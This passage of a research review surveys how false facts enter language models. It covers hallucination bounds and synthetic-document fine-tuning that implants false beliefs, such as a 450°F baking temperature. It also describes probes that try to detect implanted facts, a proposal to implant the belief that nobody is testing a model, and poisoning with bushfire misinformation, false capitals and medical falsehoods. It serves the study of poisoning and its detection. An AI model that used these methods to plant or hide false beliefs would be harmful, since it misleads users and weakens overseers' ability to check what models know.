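Let *V* be a set of valid statements and *E* a set of plausible errors. Take a mixture in which half of the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*. We can use a language model to sort them by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The result links the share of the model's own output that is wrong to the share of statements that this procedure sorts wrongly:

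$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{sorting error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The sorting can fail in two ways. The procedure may accept errors, each of which has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time. The procedure may also reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total. Unless the model is badly calibrated, it must have given the rest of their probability to errors. The factor of 2 comes from valid statements and errors each making up half of the mixture.

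The term δ measures calibration as the difference between how often the training text contains statements above the threshold and how often the model produces them. Ordinary pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. There is one right answer and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones. A well-calibrated model can do no better than give each day a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects every date, and half of its decisions are wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least

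$$2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{364} \approx 99.7\%$$

The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

### How many facts are missing

We can estimate how much a training corpus omits by counting the facts that appear in it only once. If many birthdays appear exactly once in a large sample of text, many others are probably missing altogether. Alan Turing developed this kind of estimate for samples in general. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

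The exact bound subtracts several terms from this share, *s*:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers per question and *N* is the number of training statements. For a perfectly calibrated model with *s* = 20% and 364 wrong dates, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% with a million training statements and about 18% with 100 million. It assumes that each fact is independent of the others and has only one wording.

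Missing facts are one of several causes of a model's errors. Another is that the model is too weak for the task. Krestnikov's smallest model, for example, gave more than a third of the probability to wrong solutions after training on arithmetic without errors. Kalai and colleagues add a further cause, errors copied from the training text, and cite the programmers' motto "Garbage in, garbage out". They do not analyze this cause formally, but expect it to raise the error rate further.

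Errors aren't inevitable under Kalai and colleagues' theorem, since a model could answer "I don't know" to everything, but such a model would predict its training text poorly. Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

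### Telling the two kinds of error apart

An error learned from the training text and a guess can look the same in a single reply, but asking again may help tell them apart. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If the model had learned one wrong date from a much-copied biography, it would probably have repeated that date. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can make the same guess every time, and contradictory sources could produce different answers. A better test is to search the training text for the error. For most of the wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced, the most influential passages did not support the answer.

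The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Removing a false biography can stop a model from repeating its wrong date, but the model won't learn the correct date unless another document contains it.

The results of the maths experiments may not extend to facts like birthdays. The correct solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, which is probably why it had an advantage over random errors. A birthday doesn't follow from anything else a model knows about a person. If one document gives the right date and another a wrong one, the model can only judge by how often each date appears and what kind of source it comes from.

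## A false baking temperature written into a model

Most cake recipes use an oven temperature of about 350°F (177°C), and a language model trains on many of them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of documents that gave the standard temperature as 450°F (232°C). A baking temperature affects oven settings, baking times and burns, so the researchers could test whether the model only repeated the new number or also reasoned with it.

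An implanted fact is a claim that researchers deliberately train into a model. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model does and what its activations look like.

### Forty thousand documents about one claim

The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, the researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. It included background, supporting reasons and consequences, so that the documents would agree on details the claim alone doesn't settle. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a year on Earth might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same.

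A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. For a single claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned the chatbot model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. In most experiments, each copy of the model learned only one false claim.

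Every synthetic document began with a short tag that the model did not have to predict. Without the tag and the web documents, models brought up the implanted claim in unrelated answers. If the claim was about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a question about choosing a career in healthcare policy could prompt a remark about the drug. The tag signals that such a document is coming, so the model can learn the claim without predicting it everywhere.

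The 24 false claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly the model's earlier training contradicts them.

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Plausible earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
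| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge |
| Absurdities | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The baking temperature isn't an event, so it belongs in one of the last two rows.

Belief in a false claim usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For absurd claims, belief kept growing with more documents, and the documents also had to be more varied. With the same amount of training, belief in one absurd claim was 80% when the model saw 40,000 different documents but 50% when it saw 2,000 documents repeatedly. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how deep belief in the claim would be, accounting for close to 60% of the variation on most tests.

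### Using the claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the models used the false claims without being asked about them directly. They gave the models practical tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as the safety rules on temperature in commercial bakeries. For the most indirect tests, they asked for rough estimates, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better.

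Models trained on the documents used the documents' claims in all these settings, though much less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was absurd. So did models given the claim only in a persuasive system prompt. A method that directly edits the parameters linking a subject to an attribute mostly failed.

In one published example, researchers used an invented theory that traders unconsciously prefer prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. They asked models how much universities in the north-eastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on the theory estimated $66 million, and its answer included the theory as a reason for demand. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the directly edited one $23.4 million. The theory may not explain the whole difference, because each figure comes from a single reply and the trained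 model also added $12.7 million for research partnerships.

The scores also have some weaknesses. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so a model that hedged most of the time could still score highly. The original model often favored the false version of events after the end of its training data, even before any fine-tuning. The real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and a model without training data on them would reasonably predict that they didn't happen.

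Using varied documents mattered most for the indirect tests. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on rewordings of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but much worse when they had to apply the claim. In the Pangolin experiments, rewording was enough to make a model act on a description at least some of the time. The varied baking documents probably had a larger effect because they included examples of people using the claim, such as recipes and oven manuals that assume 450°F. The model may therefore have trained on text that resembled the test tasks.

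### Arguing with the model

In August 2022, 59% of voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One of the implanted facts was that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the model given the false result only in its system prompt switched to the real one.

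Trained models also kept most of their claims when asked to find the error in a text and when they debated Claude 4 Sonnet for four rounds. The exceptions were absurd claims. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The debates were a weaker challenge than they sound. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent questions whether such a narrow result could have had such sweeping effects, but never points out that the amendment failed. The models abandoned the implanted facts much more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But the original model abandoned its correct answers about as readily when the search returned the false account, so this effect isn't specific to implanted facts.

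A trained model might only be acting as if the claims in its documents were true. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that the claims were true, then described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. The original model dropped the subtle claims and the false earlier events much more often than the trained models did.

Longer reasoning did little to reduce the model's belief in false claims. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. To lengthen its reasoning, they asked for up to 30 steps or told it to think for a full working day, among other methods. None consistently reduced belief, even with 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model mostly repeated itself. One reply about cakes mentioned that 350°F was common advice but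 still gave 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, and for plausible claims it usually switched to the false one.

When Nguyen and colleagues gave models a doubtful description and a few numbers, reasoning helped because the models could compare the two in the prompt. Qwen's prompt contained no recipes to compare with its new belief, so it had only what its parameters retained from recipes. A more capable model might retain more, but among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the implanted facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

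### Looking for truth in the activations

A model could give the false answer and still represent it internally as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, which estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token of the statement, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 3, the estimate is 95%, and if it is −3, the estimate is 5%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements get high estimates and false statements get low ones. The weights then define a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

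The researchers trained this probe on 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. They counted a result as a success only if the probe completely reversed the truth, in this case by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

The probe classified most of the false claims as true, apart from the most absurd ones. But it did the same for models that were given the claim only in a system prompt, and those models often gave it up under pressure. The probe therefore seems to measure what a model treats as true in the current conversation, which may depend only on the prompt.

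An adversarial probe is a stricter test. It uses the same formula but is also trained on implanted facts, labelled by whether they are true, so it can find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for each subject. To test the probe on a false claim about cakes, for instance, they would train it on the other 19 implanted falsehoods but leave out the one about cakes.

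This probe detected the subtle and the absurd claims, but only two of the five false events from before the training data ended and none of the events from after. This is probably because nothing in the model's earlier training conflicts with a claim about a later event. For a baking temperature, the model presumably retains some trace of the old answer, or of how badly the new one fits with everything else it learned about ovens.

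The probe's ability to detect an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, though. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into internal features, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical situations or to things being normal. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected how the documents presented the claims. The researchers had included the 20 true implanted facts in the probe's training to keep it from relying on signs of synthetic text in general. Without them, the probe caught more of the earlier events but still none of the later ones.

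The undetected claims may still differ from genuine knowledge. A subtle difference would be easy to miss with sixty subjects, and this kind of probe can only find differences that lie along a straight line.

### Famous names and explicit warnings

To see which properties of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description of the false world, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly greatly increased the model's belief in it, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

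The apparent credibility of the sources hardly affected the model's belief, which stayed about the same when the researchers rewrote the finished documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or absent. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on certain tests, but this changed much more of the text than swapping names did.

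Adding either of two warnings to the documents weakened the models' belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. The first warning, placed at the start of every document, said that it was "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The second also listed the false parts. The models could understand the warnings, since they readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked about them.

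In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which showed that models can learn to trust marked sources, one tag had a record of marking correct claims and the other of marking false ones. The famous names in the baking documents had no such record during fine-tuning, because every document supported the same claim. This difference may explain why the baking result seems to conflict with the earlier evidence.

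The baking documents also weren't paired with documents giving the correct temperature. Li and colleagues trained their model on two conflicting versions of each fact, so even a mild preference for newspapers could determine which version it favored. To predict 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, a model has to make "450" more probable whoever the author is. It could in principle learn to expect the number only after a warning, but something in training would have to favor the old answer when there is no warning, and random web documents rarely mention the temperature for baking a cake.

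The size of the effects may also explain part of the difference. The tags changed accuracy only slightly, and a change that small would be hard to notice where belief is already high. A direct test would give two groups of bakers different records on other subjects, then have each group promote a new false temperature.

One kind of warning did prevent the model from learning the false description. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt contained the description, labelled it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. After training, the model didn't give the false answers when the system prompt was absent. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's belief in false claims but didn't prevent it for every class of claim.

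Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could take its answers from the false description in the prompt, so training did less to change what it had learned about cakes.

### Getting the same depth from a prompt

Implanting facts through documents requires a new training run for each set of claims. This is slow for researchers who want to know how a model would behave under many different beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its prompt.

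Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim in a tag. They then tested the model with claims it had not been trained on. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never cited the prompt as the source, even in the model's reasoning.

On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. After training on 100 claims, the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. Each tenfold increase in the number of claims therefore added about ten percentage points:

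$$\frac{86-65}{\log_{10}(10{,}000/100)} = 10.5$$

The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000.

For consequences and rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that had learned each claim from documents about it, except for claims about events after the training data ended. These claims are the easiest to implant through documents but were among the hardest to implant through a prompt. A model that knows nothing else about an event tends to attribute the claim to the prompt.

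The beliefs were also easier to dislodge than those of models trained on documents about one claim. When Sutradhar and Roger contradicted the model twice and told it to correct itself, it kept the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. An extra stage of reinforcement learning raised the figure to 55%, but it rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag. The researchers acknowledge that this may have taught the model to hide the source rather than to believe the claim more deeply.

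They therefore looked at the activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. At each point, they counted how many of the ten most prominent words meant something like "false" or "wrong". The table shows the average count just after the model read a claim in the tag.

| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
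| Trained on documents about this claim | 0.006 | not reported |
| Trained on documents about another claim | 0.324 | not reported |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

By this measure, the model trained with the tag no longer registered false claims inside it as false. But the training also made the model less likely to register falsehoods elsewhere in the system prompt, where the count for false statements fell from 1.74 words to about a third of a word. Until the reinforcement learning stage, the lens did not predict which claims the model would defend when contradicted. So a low count is weak evidence that the model believes a particular claim.

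The method had less encouraging results with a larger model. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B used the claims in the tag mostly as instructions. It followed them about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

### Cakes in text about other things

Training on 40,000 documents about one subject can change a model in ways that ordinary reading would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models after various kinds of narrow fine-tuning, 20 of them with implanted facts. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over all the texts:

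$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here *i* numbers the texts, *n* is 10,000, and *j* is one of the first five positions in a text. For a small Gemma model trained on false baking facts, the average translated into words such as "Culinary" and the Korean for "science", even though hardly any of the texts concern baking. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the model handles cakes. When the researchers scaled up the average, added it to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

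An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used such clues to work out what each model had been trained on. It did more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models at naming the general subject, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details.

When all the fine-tuning documents concern baking, a shift towards baking helps the model predict every one of them, so fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to limit the shift to relevant text. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and better at predicting unrelated text. The shift resembles the single added vector that Wang and colleagues found to explain the hidden-cities result. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace but sometimes made the model learn the intended claim less well.

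Slocum and colleagues' main training method included as much unrelated text as this remedy calls for, and the tag helped further. Their models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often named the claim, probably because the documents had presented it as surprising. In pretraining, by contrast, text about cakes is scattered among text about everything else, and many recipes would contradict the false one. High belief rates after training on 40,000 consistent documents are therefore a poor guide to how many false recipes on the web it would take to change a model's answer.

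The training can also affect a model's answers on other subjects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, including a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. In models trained on documents about a single false claim, the average was 34.3%, although their confidence in real things hardly changed. The model trained on many claims with the tag gave 11.6%. Some apparent belief in one implanted fact may therefore be a greater tendency to rate unfamiliar things as real.

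## Misleading posts about bushfire arrests, and other errors from real text

A language model wrote the documents that gave 450°F as the baking temperature, and it was instructed to support that one claim. But people who spread misinformation often start from something true. On 6 January 2020, during severe bushfires in Australia, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people since early November, some of whom got only a caution. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook users turned this into "183 arsonists were arrested" and "over 180 arrests for arson". A state inquiry later found that only 11 of 11,744 fires "were lit with intention to cause a bush fire", according to *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022).

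Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small language model on posts of this kind. A trigger is a cue in the prompt that activates behaviour someone has planted in a model. These posts contained no triggers, so any effect on the model would have to appear in its answers to ordinary questions.

### What the model kept from the posts

The researchers trained three models on each of three versions of the training text. One version contained the misleading posts, one contained corrected versions of the same posts, and one had neutral background text in their place. The 100 passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens in the misleading version. The appendix lists the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the main text lists it as Qwen3.5.

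Each model then answered twelve prompts for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson, and none contained the false claim. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
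| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Requests for a public briefing were the most affected, with claims of arson arrests in seven of nine answers. The three models trained on the misleading posts varied a lot, with such claims in two, five and eight of their twelve answers each. But no model trained on either of the other versions gave more than one such answer.

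The corrected posts taught the models to write about charges instead of arrests, but not how many people police had charged. Two of the three models put the number at 14 in the same briefing. The misleading posts didn't reliably teach their figure of 183 either. Only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arrests gave it, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, as in "13 people were arrested for arson". Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. Finding it wouldn't have proved much, because all three versions of the training text contained the accurate statement about legal action against 183 people.

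### Count and wording, varied separately

The posts changed both the number in the police report and the description of what it counted. To see which change led models to learn the false claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that combined each number with each description. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions, which gave twelve answers per combination.

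| Passages in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The wording of the passages almost entirely determined whether a model wrote about arrests. Changing "charged" to "arrested for arson" raised the share of answers about arrests by 62.5 percentage points on average, while changing 24 to 183 raised it by 4.2 points (half an answer in twelve). Models wrote the number 183 only after training on passages that contained it. The pattern was the same with the earlier twelve prompts, but the effects were smaller.

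The false wording also replaced the true one in the models' answers. Models trained on passages about charges described the people as charged in at least half of their answers, while models trained on passages about arrests never did. One of the latter models gave the right number, 24, but said the people had been arrested for arson, so a fact-checker who compared only numbers would have missed the error.

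Tian and Rizoiu compare the result with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of something longer than its exact details. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain how training produces it in a language model. One possible explanation is that the model already knew the phrase "arrested for arson" from pretraining and only had to connect it with these fires. Nothing about bushfires makes 183 more fitting than 133, so the model had to memorise the number. Some of the wrong numbers look like garbled copies of 183, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

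The researchers also checked whether decisions that depend on the number would improve as the models stopped repeating 183. They asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100. The true number is below both. Between an early point in training and the end, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong comparisons rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133, which is also above both thresholds.

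Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models retained only that the number was large, not the number itself. The results from the control models make this less convincing. Models trained on neutral text, which never saw the posts, still produced 68 wrong results out of 96, often by answering 133. They may have confused the charges with the 183 people facing legal action of any kind. Models trained on the corrected posts produced 48 wrong results, and no model in any group ended up answering 24. The misleading posts therefore seem to have worsened a confusion that would have occurred without them.

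Putting the correct information in the prompt worked much better. When four further prompts explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the twelve answers from models trained on the misleading posts claimed there had been arson arrests. Three of the answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

The experiment covers one small model and one family of claims. The share of misleading text was also far higher than a single story would have in ordinary pretraining. In one run with only 25 passages, or 0.44% of the tokens, the model still asserted arrests in six of twelve answers. But one run isn't enough to tell how the effect depends on the amount of text.

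### A game that turns answers into decisions

To measure more precisely how a false fact affects a decision, Tian and Rizoiu invented a game called Guess the Capital. They first trained eight models on statements about capital cities that did not mention the game. For a small set of countries, one version of the training text repeated the true capital 1,000 times, and the other repeated a false one, as in "The capital of France is Berlin".

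The game uses a board of eight city cards, one for the true capital, one for the false capital from the training text, and six for other capitals. A simple program, the decoder, has to pick the capital of France using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question names four of the cards and asks whether the capital is among them. The prompt doesn't include the full board or the purpose of the answers.

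The sets of four are chosen so that the correct answers for any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions. The decoder picks the card that fits the most answers, so one wrong answer can't change the result. This invented example shows the correct answers for three of the cards, followed by the answers a confused model might give.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
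| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ottawa | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. The model answered 1 and 2 as if the capital were Berlin, and 5 and 6 as if it were Paris. The cards for Paris, Berlin and Ottawa now each fit five of the seven answers, and the decoder breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer. The decoder may pick Ottawa, although no training text connected Ottawa with France.

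To get each answer, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "true" and "false". Let ℓ(*S*) be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names the four cards in *S*, and let ℓ(*S*ᶜ) be the same difference for the other four cards. The probability of "yes" is then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(S) - \ell(S^{c})\right]\right)$$

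where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ℓ(*S*) is 3 and ℓ(*S*ᶜ) is 1, for example, *p* is σ(1), or 73%, and the answer counts as "yes". A general tendency to prefer the word "true" raises both terms equally, so it cancels out.

### A false answer with few false decisions

The researchers also tested each fact directly. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the average log-probability per token it assigned to the true and false names. The table shows these results next to those from the game for six of the eight models. The columns marked "control" are for models trained on the true statements.

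| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False card picked (control) | False card picked | True card picked (control) | True card picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
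| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but the decoder picked its card in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. This was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models, so false training did affect decisions, though far less than one would expect from the direct tests.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of this drop came from changing the type of question. The model still preferred the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had eight names to choose from instead of two. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, its answer matched the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on the truth. Combining seven such answers reduced the share to 21.3%.

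The gap may exist partly because the smaller Qwen models trained on the false statements in only five sentence patterns, and these were much more like the direct tests than like the game. In the baking experiments, varied documents also mattered most when a model had to apply the false claim.

The direct test also counts any preference for the false capital, however slight, as a complete failure. The training text for the smaller Qwen models still contained 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones. In a companion experiment with the same training method, the false capital's share of the preference between the two names averaged only about 0.61 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A result of 100% in the direct tests can therefore reflect a rather weak preference.

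### Facts that pass the test and still change decisions

The same weakness in the direct test can make a fact look safe when training has nearly reversed it. In runs with 500 false statements per country, both small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With the smaller model, false training switched the decoder's pick from the true card to the false one in 63 games, 26 of which involved countries that had passed the direct test. With the larger model, the pick switched in 18 games, 12 of which involved such countries. Between two models trained on the truth, the pick switched this way in only about three games for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

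The size of the preference shows why. In the cases that the smaller model passed, the true capital's average lead had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. In the cases it failed, the lead had fallen from 16.4 to −0.30. Both groups ended up close to zero, on opposite sides, and false decisions increased by about the same amount in each. An auditor who recorded the size of the lead would have noticed the drop in the first group.

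Passing this test doesn't guarantee a true statement in free text either. In another experiment, Llama wrote the false capital in 17 answers, including ten where it had favoured the true capital in the test.

False training also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma's true picks fell by 26.4 points, while its false picks rose by only 10.3, so most of the lost games went to the six other cards. Mixed answers can cause this, as in the Ottawa example. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got worse only on questions that separated the true capital from the false one. In a separate run, Gemma also got worse on questions where both capitals were in the same group, so that run's training seems to have damaged its ability to answer such questions in general.

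A model can also carry a false capital into other answers by writing it down. After training on false capitals, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency of Chile's capital. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, the model gave an answer that fitted the false city 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it answered directly. Writing out reasoning steps, which helped GPT-5 recall stored facts, can therefore also bring a false fact into an answer that would otherwise have been right.

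### What truthful correction repaired

Further training on unrelated text didn't remove the false capitals. After 2,048 more training steps on text that left out the affected countries, Qwen2.5-1.5B began its answers with the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the false statements had entered the training text. When they had been added beside the true ones, correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the decoder picked the true card in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before correction. Some effect of the false training remained. When the researchers explicitly told the corrected models to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for models that had never had false training.

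The result was much worse when the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but the decoder picked that capital's card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from picking at random. Models given the same correction without earlier false training reached 88.4%.

Tian and Rizoiu summarise this as correction restoring the answer "but not the decisions built on it". The decoder picked the false card in only 25 of 825 games, so the models were not still acting on the false capitals. Before correction, these models had led the decoder to the true card in 81% to 94% of games, even though they preferred the false capital in the direct tests. After correction, they answered "true" about equally often whether the right answer was "true" or "false". They did badly even on questions whose answer was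 the same whether the capital was Paris or Berlin. Correction had therefore taught the models the right capitals but damaged their ability to answer yes-or-no questions about them.

It isn't known why this happened only to the models with earlier false training. The result comes from three runs of one small model. The researchers tried other models and other facts, such as postal abbreviations, but either the models couldn't play the game well enough to begin with or the control models also lost the ability during correction. Those runs can't show whether earlier false training makes correction more harmful, but they show that the correction has to be tested on tasks that use the fact, as well as on the fact itself.

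### Medical misinformation in training text

A broad knowledge test can fail to detect a false fact that a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model preferred the false location in all 12 questions written to test it, but it correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location in MMLU, a widely used test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Its overall MMLU score was 69.3%, compared with 69.6% for a control model trained on the true location. Both had lost about eight points from the original 77.4%, so without the control, almost all of that loss could have been mistaken for an effect of the false text.

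Alber and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They added machine-written medical misinformation to The Pile, the public training corpus that was the source of the skyscraper and moose examples. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and popular open benchmarks did not detect the affected models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers but does not make clear whether this means percentage points.

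In this case the error certainly came through training, because the researchers put it in the training data. In a corpus of 160 billion tokens, the size of the one that Chang and colleagues searched, even 0.001% would be 1.6 million tokens. The misleading bushfire posts came to only 4,500. A percentage alone therefore gives a poor idea of how much false text a model was trained on, especially when that text concentrates on a few subjects.

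Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch harmful answers without finding the documents that caused them. Their system compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of how medical concepts relate. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content. According to the review, 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

### Terms that nobody meant to teach

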